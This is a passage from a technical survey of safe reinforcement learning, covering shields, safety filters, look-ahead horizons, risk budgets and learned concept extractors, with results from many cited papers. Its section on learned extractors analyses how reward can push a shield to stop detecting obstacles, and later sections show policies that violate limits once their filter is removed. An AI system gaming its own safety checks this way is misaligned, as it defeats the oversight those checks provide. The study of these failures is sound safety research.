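One remedy for a short-sighted rule is to have the shield consider several future steps. Yang and colleagues tried this in Pacman, where a longer horizon requires sensors for more distant squares and a larger compiled circuit:

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Compiling (s) | Evaluating (s) | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
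| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 | 27.39 | – | – |

Each extra step in the horizon made the agent safer, with the largest gain from the second. The paper gives no return or violation figures for a four-step horizon. If each of the 600,000 training steps needed one evaluation at that horizon, training would take about 190 days.

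Shields based on model checking can look further ahead. Model checking algorithms use a model of the environment to compute the probability of reaching a bad state. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, used model checking to look ten steps ahead in their own version of Pac-Man. Their shield blocks an action if its risk is more than a chosen multiple of the lowest risk among the available actions.

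To keep the model manageable, Jansen and colleagues left out the dots that Pac-Man collects, since these affect the score but not his safety. This reduced a typical maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². The shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84% with one ghost and from 4% to 40% with two. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four ghosts in a still larger maze, the agent never won. They explain that ten steps are too few to keep several ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man.

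Even a much longer horizon can be too short. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested shielding in an environment where the agent first chooses between two roads and then follows one for 100 steps. The more rewarding road is dangerous. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the final policy took that road and 40.1% of its runs were unsafe, the same share as without a shield. With a horizon of 100 or more, no runs were unsafe.

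In another of their environments, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag it in. Extending the horizon from 6 to 200 steps reduced the share of unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%. It also lowered the average reward from 24.61 to 1.24, because the riskier checkpoints come later.

### Limiting the risk of a whole run

A shield that checks each step separately can let the total risk exceed the limit. In an example from *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026), the agent has two chances to take a gamble that carries a 10% risk, then faces an unavoidable 10% risk at the end of every run.

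Suppose the limit is 20%. At the first chance, gambling once and then playing safe gives a risk of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the shield allows the gamble. At the second chance, the same calculation for the rest of the run gives 0.19 again, so the shield allows the second gamble too. An agent that gambles both times has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which exceeds the limit.

Keeping a record of past risks does not fully solve the problem. In the environment that Heck and colleagues use for their main proof, the agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. We can picture each room as having a safe door and a fatal one. If the limit on the risk of death is 50%, a policy that would take the fatal door in only one of the rooms is acceptable, whichever room it is, but a policy that would take it in both is certain to die.

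A shield that observes the agent in the first room has no information about what the agent would have done in the second. If the shield allows the fatal door in both rooms, it permits the policy that always dies. If it blocks the fatal door in either room, it interferes with an acceptable policy. Heck and colleagues prove that for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave all acceptable policies alone. If the limit is zero, the older rejecting shields can do both.

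Their own solution gives up some of the policy's freedom. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then adds choices from past runs one at a time, as long as the worst policy the shield would then permit stays within the limit. The resulting shield is guaranteed to be safe and permits considerably more than the cautious alternatives, though it can require many recorded choices.

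The shield must not change in the middle of a run. In the example with two rooms, a shield that adapts during the run would allow the fatal door in whichever room the agent entered, because it had not yet allowed the one in the other room. The agent would always die, even though each version of the shield would be safe by itself.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) has the policy commit in advance to how much risk it will allow in each situation. The agent starts with a risk budget equal to the limit for the whole run. With each action, it assigns a budget to every situation that might follow. The average of these budgets, weighted by probability, can't exceed the current budget, and none may be lower than the smallest risk achievable from that situation. In the example with two rooms, the agent could assign 1 to the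 first room and 0 to the second, which would permit the fatal door only in the first.

Unlike reweighting, this approach restricts the available actions directly, so the policy cannot exceed the risk limit, however much reward it would gain. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the limit holds during and after training, and it held in all their test environments, including a version of Pacman with over 100,000 states and a risk limit of 1%.

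The shielded agents generally learned a little more slowly than unshielded ones, and much more slowly in two environments where the direct route to the goal led through lava. They still earned more reward than agents trained with two standard methods for constrained learning. The proof requires knowing the probabilities of all safety-relevant events, which is realistic for a small game but much less so for traffic.

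Simpler shields also work when the model is accurate. In a test by Pranger and Könighofer, an agent without a shield learned to cross a slippery cliff and earned a reasonable reward, but it fell into lava throughout training. Shielded agents had few accidents and earned high rewards early on.

### Shields that learn from experience

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designers know which events can follow an action, but not how likely each one is. Their shield estimates a range for each probability by counting how often the events occur during training. Suppose the risk of an action is estimated at between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it.

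A cautious shield cannot distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one the agent has hardly tried, so it may block the actions that would provide the missing data. Brorholt and colleagues have the agent ignore the shield and pick a random action on 5% of its steps, and they recompute the shield every 1,000 runs. In most of their five environments, the agent committed about as many violations during training as it did with a shield computed from the true probabilities.

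The exception was a task in which an aircraft must avoid another plane. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of runs, although the shield's threshold was 5%. Usually no action met the threshold, so the shield allowed those closest to the safest one. Brorholt and colleagues also noticed that the agent visits high-reward states more often, which narrows those states' estimated ranges and makes them look safer than unexplored ones. Reward can therefore influence what a shield permits even though the safety calculation doesn't include it.

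Another approach is to learn the long-term consequences of the rule. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, apply the reweighting formula to options, which are sequences of actions the agent commits to, such as driving to the next intersection. They calculate an option's safety by multiplying the safety probabilities at each step, then averaging the product over the ways the option might unfold. An option with three steps that are each 95% safe is about 86% safe.

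A separate network, the safety critic, learns to predict this product. After each step, training moves the critic's estimate towards the safety of that step multiplied by the estimated safety of the rest of the option. This takes no more logical computation than an ordinary one-step shield. The correct value doesn't depend on the policy that chooses between options, so reward affects which situations the critic learns about but not the values it should learn.

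One test map imitates inertia by giving the car a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous action, so an agent that turns away from pedestrians at the last moment may still hit them. Compared with a one-step logic shield, a critic trained in advance reduced violations by 98%, and a critic that learned alongside the policy reduced them by 75%. On a larger map, where the safe route required a long detour, the agents with one-step shields had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. The option-level agents did reach it, with almost no violations when the critic was trained in advance.

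These results show that a shield can learn to account for inertia even when the rule doesn't include it. But Ascari and colleagues supplied the options, used noise-free sensors and assumed the rules were correct. The critic learns only from the safety probabilities those rules produce. It can learn that braking late endangers a pedestrian, but it would never learn to avoid a cyclist that the rules don't mention.

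## What happens when the shield's facts are learned during training?

In most of those experiments, reward could change the policy but not the facts that the shield used, because the sensors were either perfect or trained in advance and then kept fixed. If a car learns to recognise obstacles while it learns to drive, reward can change those facts too. Yang and colleagues' shield lets gradients pass through its logic into the network that recognises obstacles. Each update can then change what the shield detects, in whatever direction raises the objective.

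### One car and one obstacle

As a hypothetical example, suppose there is an obstacle on the road. Accelerating causes a crash with probability 0.9, and braking is always safe. The base policy gives each action a probability of 0.5.

If the extractor gives the obstacle a probability of *b*, the shield calculates that accelerating is safe with probability s = 1 − 0.9b. Reweighting the two actions gives

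probability of accelerating = s / (1 + s),

and the layer's own estimate that the shielded policy is safe comes to

safety score = (1 + s²) / (1 + s).

The true crash risk is 0.9 times the probability of accelerating, whatever the extractor outputs.

| Obstacle probability | Shielded acceleration | Layer's safety score | True crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
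| 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

When the extractor's probability for the obstacle falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the car accelerates about twice as often and its crash risk rises from 0.20 to 0.41. Yet the layer's safety score improves from 0.84 to 0.92. An extractor that is certain of the obstacle also scores 0.92, but the car using it crashes only a fifth as often as the car whose extractor gives 0.2.

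If accelerating earns one point and braking earns nothing, the expected reward also rises from 0.22 to 0.45. A crash penalty would reduce this incentive, and if the penalty is above about 1.11 points, detecting the obstacle earns more expected reward. But designers often add a shield because they don't trust the reward to penalise every danger enough.

Reward is therefore higher, and the safety loss lower, at an obstacle probability of 0.2 than at 0.8. But at 0.8, a small step that reduces the safety loss would raise the obstacle probability, because the safety score is lowest at about 0.65. With the base policy held fixed, training on the safety loss alone from there would make the extractor certain that the obstacle is present.

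Reward can push the extractor past that low point. With a safety weight of α = 1, at the upper end of the range that worked best for Yang and colleagues, the pull of reward at an obstacle probability of 0.8 is more than twice as strong as the opposing pull from the safety loss. The combined objective keeps improving as the obstacle probability falls from 1 to 0, and below 0.65 both terms favour lowering it further. The low point also moves with the base policy. If training has already raised the base policy's probability of accelerating to 0.9, the low point is at about 0.84, so both terms favour lowering the obstacle probability from 0.8.

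In real training, the base policy would keep changing, and the safety loss could also fall because the car learned to brake. The example shows only that the objective allows the other solution. That solution is a form of vacuous satisfaction, and a car trained on reward has no "stop" labels to count against it.

### How much direct evidence is there?

Very few experiments have tested whether reward distorts concepts in this way. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) came closest, with agents that play Atari games by following rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". The positions of the player and the ladders come from the game's memory, but the agent has to learn what relations such as "left of" and "on the ladder" mean. For each relation, a small network receives the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and outputs a degree of truth.

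In Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders to reach its child on the top platform. In a simplified version without enemies, agents that learned the relations from reward alone scored 1,280 on average, compared with 3,683 for agents given definitions written by experts. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the scores were 953 and 983, respectively. Shindo and colleagues write that training on reward alone often produces relations that are wrong or that people can't interpret. They did not check the relations against a correct answer, so their evidence is these scores and maps of where each relation is active.

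The paper's own method adds a second loss, which pulls each relation towards a general definition written by a large language model. This raised the Kangaroo score to 3,625 with definitions from one model and 3,540 with another. When the weight on this loss was too low, some relations still acquired the wrong meaning. "On the ladder" became biased towards the top platform, even for ladders further down, and the paper suggests that the large reward for reaching the top was responsible. "Left of the ladder" sometimes became active for a ladder on a different platform, an error with no obvious benefit for the player.

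Reward also improved some of the relations. Agents that used the language models' definitions unchanged scored only 910 and 1,112 in Kangaroo, and performance rose as the learned relations moved away from those definitions. Being left of a ladder is a reason to go right only if the player is on the same platform, and the general definitions did not capture this well. It does little harm if "left of the ladder" comes to mean "in a good position to go right" in a rule for choosing moves, but the same change in a shield could narrow "obstacle" to "obstacle worth braking for".

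After this first stage, Shindo and colleagues froze the relations and trained the rest of the agent in the full game. They say freezing prevents concepts from drifting under short-term reward pressure. They leave joint training for future work, so their results don't show how far the concepts would have drifted if they hadn't been frozen. The policy was still under reward pressure. In the full version of Kangaroo, their agent had the highest return, 8,155, but reached the child only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 times for the agent with expert definitions.

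*End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (2024) describes another way a policy can misuse its symbols. Its perception network predicts the coordinates of objects on the screen. The policy can use an object's coordinates only when that object is present, because otherwise the policy "will exploit the coordinates of missing objects". Those coordinates can carry information that helps the policy earn reward, even though they don't describe a position.

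These cases make the mechanism plausible, but neither involves a safety shield. A direct test would repeat the experiments on logic shields, let the reward gradient reach the sensors, and compare the sensor outputs with the true facts throughout training. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Marconato and colleagues say that reasoning shortcuts are relatively underexplored in neuro-symbolic reinforcement learning and that most work in the field uses environments where the symbols are given.

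*Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL* (Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl, 2026) compares three ways to use a rule: correcting the actions of a trained policy, correcting actions during training as well, and training part of the network to follow the rule. In the study, a robot's gripper counts as "at the block" if its measured position is above the block and within a set distance. Definitions like this one were handwritten and evaluated on the simulator's state, so reward could not change them.

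### Training the extractor on its own loss

One defence is to train the extractor on concept labels as well as reward. The usual way to combine them is to minimise

L = L_reward + λ L_concepts,

where λ is the weight of the concept labels. In the car example, suppose that every label correctly says "obstacle", accelerating earns one point, and there is no safety loss. With λ = 0.3, the best obstacle probability for the combined objective is about 0.66, because a slightly wrong concept earns enough extra reward to compensate for the label error. The crash risk is then 0.26, compared with 0.08 for a correct extractor. With λ = 1, the labels win and the probability goes to 1. The designers would have to know in advance how strong the reward's pull will be.

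*Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) avoids this trade-off by not using reward to train the extractor. The extractor reads the raw state and assigns a probability to each complete description of it. A compiled circuit gives zero probability to impossible descriptions, such as a Sudoku cell containing two digits. The system takes the most probable description, blocks every action whose precondition is false in that description, and rescales the probabilities of the remaining actions.

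At the end of each episode, the algorithm updates the policy from reward while the extractor stays frozen. After every 1,000 steps, it trains the extractor separately on a record of past actions. Each action has a label *y*, which is 1 if the action kept to the constraints and 0 if it broke them. If P is the extractor's probability that the action was allowed, the loss is

−[ y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P) ].

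Reward does not appear in this formula, so the extractor can reduce its loss only by predicting violations more accurately. In the car example, if accelerating is allowed only on a clear road, then P = 1 − b. After a crash, the loss is 0.22 if the obstacle probability was 0.8 and 1.61 if it was 0.2, so training on a crash raises the obstacle probability. One in ten accelerations into the obstacle ends without a crash and gets the opposite label, so the average loss is lowest at b = 0.9.

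Han and colleagues tested the method on puzzles in which the agent makes one move at a time. In the queens puzzle, it places queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. In visual Sudoku, it has to recognise handwritten digits before it can tell which moves are legal. The table shows the percentage of training episodes with at least one violation:

| Task | No shield | Probabilistic logic shield | Neuro-symbolic action masking |
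|---|---|---|---|
| 4 queens | 99.8 | 10.4 | 2.3 |
| 8 queens | 100 | 41.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 queens | 100 | 98.2 | 1.5 |
| Visual Sudoku, 2 × 2 | 60.0 | 16.1 | 6.1 |
| Visual Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 100 | 53.7 | 2.5 |

The new method also earned more reward on the two hardest tasks, scoring 1.0 versus −1.6 on ten queens and 0.8 versus −1.4 on 5 × 5 visual Sudoku.

The difference is large, but it doesn't measure the benefit of freezing alone, because the new method blocks actions outright while the logic shield only makes them less likely. The baseline description also omits how the logic shield got its facts. When Han and colleagues replaced the circuit with an ordinary neural network, performance became highly unstable, so the information encoded in the circuit about which descriptions are possible must account for part of the success. A separate loss removes the incentive to misread a concept but doesn't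 guarantee that the network will learn to read it correctly.

The violation rate is above zero because the extractor starts untrained and often describes the board incorrectly at first, which lets illegal moves through. The rate drops to nearly zero as training continues, but the percentages in the table include the early episodes. The hard constraint was in place from the first move, but it guaranteed only that each move was legal on the board as the extractor described it.

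The supervision was light in that the method needs only one yes-or-no label per move, even though the 5 × 5 visual Sudoku has 125 propositions about the state. People or an automatic detector can supply the label. But an agent that learns from its own violations has to commit some first. An illegal move in Sudoku is harmless and easy to check. For a car, a comparable label might require a collision, a simulator or a human judgement about what would have happened.

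A violation label also doesn't specify which fact made the action illegal, so an extractor can still confuse pedestrians with red lights, as it could with "stop" labels. The rewards and violations that Han and colleagues report would not reveal this confusion.

### The policy still chooses the data

Freezing the extractor during policy updates keeps gradients from reaching it, but the policy still influences which situations the extractor learns from. If the extractor mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and the shield blocks acceleration, the car never collects the example that would correct the mistake. If the extractor instead misses an obstacle and the car hits it, the collision provides a label that can correct the mistake. This asymmetry makes the system more cautious, at least in situations it encounters often.

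As the policy improves, it also reaches new situations, so labels collected only at the start would mainly cover the situations that an untrained policy reaches. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) therefore alternates between training the concept network and training the policy. In each cycle, the current policy plays for a while, people label some of the situations it encountered, and the concept network trains on those labels. The algorithm then freezes the concept network and trains the policy on reward.

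To save labels, Ye and colleagues train several concept networks and request labels for the situations where the networks disagree most. They also skip many consecutive frames because these are nearly identical. Three of their five games needed at most 500 labels and the other two at most 5,000, with no loss of performance. GPT-4o could replace the human labellers in some of the games but not all.

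Ye and colleagues introduced freezing to save labels, not to prevent reward from distorting concepts. They treat joint training with unlimited labels as the upper bound on concept accuracy, so joint training may be safe enough when labels are plentiful and heavily weighted. A system trained for a long time on reward with only occasional labels is closer to the λ = 0.3 case.

### Reward as evidence about symbols

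An extractor can also learn from reward without being rewarded for misreading its input. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) trained agents on tasks that depend on what has happened so far, such as visiting a pickaxe, some lava and a door in any order. A reward machine is a small diagram of states that records progress through such a task and assigns a reward to each state. The agent is given the diagram but no information about what a pickaxe, lava or a door looks like.

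A network takes each image and outputs a probability for each symbol. The reward machine uses these probabilities to predict the sequence of rewards, and training reduces the difference between the predicted and actual rewards. If the network assigns a high probability to a door that isn't there, the reward machine predicts a reward that the agent doesn't receive, and the network's loss increases. The policy is still trained to maximise reward, but the symbol network is trained only to predict it. In the shield example, by contrast, training pushes the extractor toward any output that leads to more reward, whether or not it is accurate.

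A single reward at the end of the task gives too little information for this. It shows that the last object completed the task, but not which object it was or what the agent visited before it. Umili and colleagues therefore gave partial rewards that increased as the agent got closer to finishing.

Even then, the rewards often don't determine every symbol. If the agent may visit the pickaxe, lava and door in any order, the network can assign their names in any of 3! = 6 ways and still predict every reward. Their environment also has gems and empty cells, which don't matter for this task. The network can label each of them "gem" or "empty", which gives four combinations for each of the six assignments, or 24 maps in total. Umili and colleagues call such misreadings unremovable reasoning shortcuts, because they would remain even if the agent observed every possible sequence of events.

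They developed an algorithm that finds all of these maps. It starts with short sequences and discards a map as soon as it predicts a wrong reward. It also stops extending a sequence once further symbols can't change the result. With five symbols, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible maps. For tasks that involved visiting objects, some of them in a fixed order, an average of 27.3 maps fit, including the intended one. Adding objects that had to be avoided reduced the average to 6.

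Umili and colleagues consider these numbers relatively low, while Marconato and colleagues, whose overview shares an author with the original paper, call the number of shortcuts extremely high. Both descriptions are defensible. The rewards rule out most misreadings, since fewer than 1% of the possible maps fit, but when more than one map fits, more experience can't settle what the symbols mean.

Despite the shortcuts, the agents received nearly as much reward as agents given the correct symbols from the start, especially when the input was the agent's position rather than an image. They generally did much better than agents with a recurrent network, which has a memory but no knowledge of the task. Marconato and colleagues explain that these shortcuts only rename the symbols. A network that swaps "pickaxe" and "door" still distinguishes the two objects and correctly counts how many the agent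 has visited.

The same would hold for a shield whose extractor swaps "pedestrian" and "red light", as long as the rule treats them alike, but not if the extractor merges "obstacle" with "clear road", because those have different consequences. The finding about single tasks therefore does not apply to the car that stops detecting obstacles. Marconato and colleagues warn that renaming may also cause harm later, when an agent uses its symbols in a new task. For example, an agent that has swapped "gem" and "pickaxe" will fetch the wrong object first if the new task requires the gem before the pickaxe.

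Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, removed the known diagram as well, so the system had to learn both the symbols and the structure of the task from rewards. It generally outperformed recurrent networks, and its advantage was largest on tasks with objects to avoid. Dewidar and Umili attribute this to the immediate negative reward for touching one, which clearly signals what the system has just seen. They compared the agents only by reward, so it isn't known whether any learned symbol corresponds to a single kind of object.

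## What does a policy learn when its actions are corrected?

Even when its facts are perfect, a shield changes what a policy learns, because the policy receives rewards for actions it did not choose. The effect is clearest when the shield projects the policy's action onto the nearest permitted one. For quantities such as speeds and steering angles, roboticists usually call a shield a safety filter.

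If the policy proposes an action *u* in situation *x*, the filter executes

Φ(x, u) = the permitted action *a* that minimises ‖a − u‖².

If the permitted actions form a convex region, there is only one such action. A proposal that is already permitted stays as it is.

### Two places for the filter

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) compares two ways of training with projection. In one, the filter is part of the environment, so the learning algorithm records the policy's proposed action and the reward that followed but has no information about the correction. In the other, the filter is the last layer of the policy network, so training also computes how the executed action depends on the proposed one. This gives training more direct information, but each update requires differentiating through an optimisation problem.

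Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same for both placements, since a given network produces the same executed actions in each. For some algorithms, training is identical too. These algorithms sample each action from a distribution and learn a value for each situation, but not for individual actions. The two placements differ for deterministic policies, which give a single action for each situation. A deterministic policy learns from a critic, a second network that estimates the future reward from taking each action in a given situation.

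### Action aliasing

Suppose the limit is 1. Whether the policy proposes 3 or 10, the filter executes 1. The reward and the next situation are the same in both cases, so training does not distinguish between the two proposals. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

Now suppose the reward is −(a − 0.8)², where *a* is the executed action, so the best action is 0.8. At an executed action of 1, the slope of the reward is −0.4, so a slightly lower action would increase the reward. Training multiplies this slope by the rate at which the executed action changes with the proposal to get the gradient for the proposal. Above the limit, that rate is zero because the filter always executes 1. The gradient is therefore zero, and a policy that proposes 3 keeps proposing 3.

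When an action consists of several quantities, these rates form a matrix called the Jacobian. For an agent that is over its speed limit but within its steering limit, the Jacobian is

[ 0 0 ]
[ 0 1 ].

The matrix is rank-deficient, so the executed action can change in fewer directions than the proposal can. Training can still improve the steering but not the speed, which is over its limit. If the steering is also over its limit, every entry is zero and training can improve neither.

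This calculation applies when the filter is a layer of the policy. When the filter is part of the environment, the same information is missing from the critic's data. Proposals of 3 and 10 always lead to the same result, so an accurate critic gives them the same value. Its estimate is flat beyond the limit, so Markgraf and colleagues call it a flat-lining critic. An inaccurate critic's estimate usually has some slope there, which may happen to point the right way. They therefore expect aliasing to do less harm when the filter is in the environment than when it is a layer of the policy, where the rank-deficient Jacobian affects every update regardless of the critic's accuracy.

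Randomness can also help, because a policy can learn from proposals that happen to fall below the limit. If proposals follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a policy centred on 3 makes such a proposal about 2% of the time, while one centred on 10 practically never does.

If the reward rises with speed, so that 1 is the best permitted action, every proposal of 1 or more earns the maximum reward, and training has no mistake to correct. This resembles a reasoning shortcut. A policy that proposes 3 and one that proposes 10 behave identically with the filter on, but without it they act at 3 and 10.

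### Penalising corrections

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes, typically

w ‖u − Φ(x, u)‖²,

where *w* is a weight. With w = 0.1, proposing 3 costs 0.4 and proposing 10 costs 8.1, so the policy again has a reason to move towards the limit.

When the filter is a layer of the policy, a penalty in the reward doesn't fix the Jacobian, so designers add the penalty directly to the policy's training loss. This penalty moves a forbidden proposal only as far as the limit, even if the best action lies well inside it, and doesn't account for later corrections. Markgraf and colleagues propose training another critic to predict all the future penalties that follow from a proposal.

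They tested these methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a robot around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table shows the results for a deterministic policy with the filter in the environment. Each cell gives the average return, where higher is better, and then the average number of corrections:

| Task | No penalty | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 2 |
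|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 / 0.0 | −13.2 / 0.0 | −29.3 / 0.0 | −45.5 / 0.0 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 / 194 | −49.8 / 170 | −43.8 / 64 | −42.8 / 46 |
| Navigation | −34.2 / 84 | −34.2 / 86 | −32.7 / 80 | −48.1 / 97 |
| Energy | −16.1 / 17 | −18.7 / 3 | −20.0 / 0.4 | −20.9 / 0 |

The penalty worked best on the quadrotor, where the position that earns the most reward is also safe. In the energy task, it eliminated the corrections but lowered the return. In the navigation task, an obstacle always lies between the robot and its goal, so the best route runs close to the limit. The heaviest penalty in this task led to more corrections and a worse return. The effect was stronger for an algorithm with random actions, whose corrections rose from 57 without a penalty to 100 with w = 1.

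More corrections don't necessarily mean larger ones. A squared penalty can favour frequent small violations over rare large ones, because ten corrections of 0.1 add a tenth as much to the penalty as one correction of 1. Markgraf and colleagues count the corrections in these results but don't give their size, so it is unclear how far beyond the limit the penalised policies would have gone without correction.

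Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy gave lower returns on three of the four tasks, and several training runs failed to converge. With the better of the two remedies, this placement always did at least as well as a penalised policy with the filter in the environment, but it took about 3 to 12 times as much computation.

### Switching the filter off

The direct way to find out what a policy has learned is to remove its filter. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, did this with a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a figure-eight path. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the path, so following the path exactly meant breaking the rule. The highest possible return was 250. The policies trained with a filter also started each episode in a safe state and paid a penalty for corrections, with weight α:

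| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Training with the filter raised the filtered return by up to 7%, but the policy with the highest filtered return could hardly follow the path without the filter. Raising α to 10 removed most of this dependence and reduced the filtered return by only 1.6%, although the unfiltered results then varied widely.

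Even so, every policy broke the limits once the filter was off, though heavier penalties led to fewer violations. The penalty had taught the quadrotor to fly without the filter, but not to always stay within the limits. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise keeping the filter on.

Policies can also come to depend on a shield that blocks actions outright instead of projecting them. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested such a shield in a game with two competing snakes. All the trained agents did about equally well with the shield on, but with it off, the agent trained without a shield beat every agent trained with one, including those that had lost 100 points for each blocked action. The paper suggests that shielded agents learn from actions that might lead to a violation, but get less information about the actions that immediately cause one.

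*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports the most extreme result. Three simulated robots had to cross an arena with four obstacles. They trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, while a filter corrected their actions. After training, every robot still reached its goal without the filter, but 98.3% of the episodes included a collision.

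Gadipudi and colleagues attribute this to aliasing. The critic had learned that driving at another robot was harmless, because the filter had always prevented the crash. An algorithm that learned only from the executed actions collided in 8.0% of episodes, which supports this explanation. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so aliasing may not account for the whole gap. With sixteen robots, both collided in every episode. The filter had kept the robots out of near-collisions during training, so neither policy had any data on what to do in one.

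### When policies learn to avoid corrections

Some policies come to need less correction. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a simulated car learned to drift along a path. The filter made large changes to the car's steering plan early in training and smaller ones later. This evidence comes from three training episodes and doesn't show how the car would drive without the filter.

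*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports that robots in a competitive game learned strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. According to the paper, using the same filter in training and deployment is critical to the method.

The difference probably depends on how much reward the policy loses when its actions are corrected. In the drifting task, heavily corrected episodes still ended early because the car strayed too far from the path, so better proposals earned more reward. In the example with a limit of 1, a policy that proposes 10 loses no reward by being corrected to 1 if 1 is the best permitted action. Training therefore does little to reduce a policy's reliance on a filter that corrects its actions without lowering its reward.

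### Does filtering limit performance?

Another objection is that filters prevent agents from finding the best behaviour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) gives an example in which a vehicle has to reach a goal without running out of fuel. The shield makes the vehicle turn back and recharge whenever it might drift too far from a station. In very short episodes, the shielded agent never reached the goal, while an unshielded one often did by taking the risk of running out. The disadvantage faded in longer episodes.

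*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a suitable filter need not reduce the best achievable performance. The paper calls an action safe if the agent can afterwards avoid failure forever, with certainty. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and never changes a safe action.

Suppose that such a filter exists and stays the same, that the agent starts in a state from which it can avoid failure, that the environment and the reward don't change over time, and that rewards are bounded. The theorem then has three parts:

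- The agent never fails during training, whatever algorithm it uses.
- An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge in ordinary environments of this kind also converges with the filter.
- If a policy's filtered return is within ε of the best possible filtered return, it is also within ε of the return of the best safe policy.

The last part holds because every filtered policy behaves safely and the filter leaves every safe policy unchanged. Filtered policies and safe policies therefore have the same set of possible behaviours, and so the same best return.

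Each assumption matters in practice. If the true limit is 1 and the best action is 0.8, a cautious filter with a limit of 0.5 blocks the best action. The comparison is also only with other safe policies, so an agent that earns more by risking running out of fuel does not contradict the theorem.

The theorem also does not ensure that a neural network will find the best policy in a reasonable time. In the pendulum task of Markgraf and colleagues, the algorithm with random actions, run with the filter, scored −177 without a penalty and −25 with a penalty weight of 0.5. The filter was the same in both cases, so the better behaviour was also available without the penalty. Raising the weight to 1 lowered the score to −114, so the penalty needs careful tuning.

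Oh and colleagues tested their approach with a simulated car on two standard tasks, repeating each experiment five times. Their filters used learned networks and were only approximately perfect. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a learned safe manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a known safe state, such as a standstill. Agents trained with this filter had no violations during training. The other filter relied directly on a network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter. Agents with either filter matched or exceeded the returns of agents trained without one.

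The theorem is compatible with the evidence that policies depend on the filter, because it applies to the policy and filter together and requires the same filter at deployment. In the quadrotor experiment, the combination with the best return scored 214.1, but its policy scored only 31.2 without the filter.

### Separating safety from the task

If the filter stays on permanently, the policy may not need to learn about safety. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea. One set of networks learns to predict harm and correct dangerous actions. The task policy learns only from the task reward, and all its actions pass through the filter. Earlier methods often put safety and reward into the same objective, where an update that improves one can worsen the other.

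The filter is itself a network, and its training minimises

‖executed − proposed‖² + λ · max(0, predicted harm + δ),

where the predicted harm is the worst violation that would follow even if the agent acted as safely as possible from then on. It is negative when the agent can avoid any violation. The number δ is a safety margin, and λ sets the weight of safety. If no safe action exists, projection has no answer, but this formula still favours the action with the least predicted harm.

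In simulation, a humanoid robot had to walk without entering an area that represented the space around a person. With a filter, it stayed out in 99.95% of runs, compared with 80.37% without one, and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. The robot learned to fall away from the person when a strong push made it lose its balance, and it avoided the area in 85.45% of those runs.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version in which the task policy did not learn through the filter. That version had a return of 9.0 on a driving task, compared with 19.2 for the full system. The policy therefore needs to learn how the filter will change its actions, even though it has no safety objective of its own.

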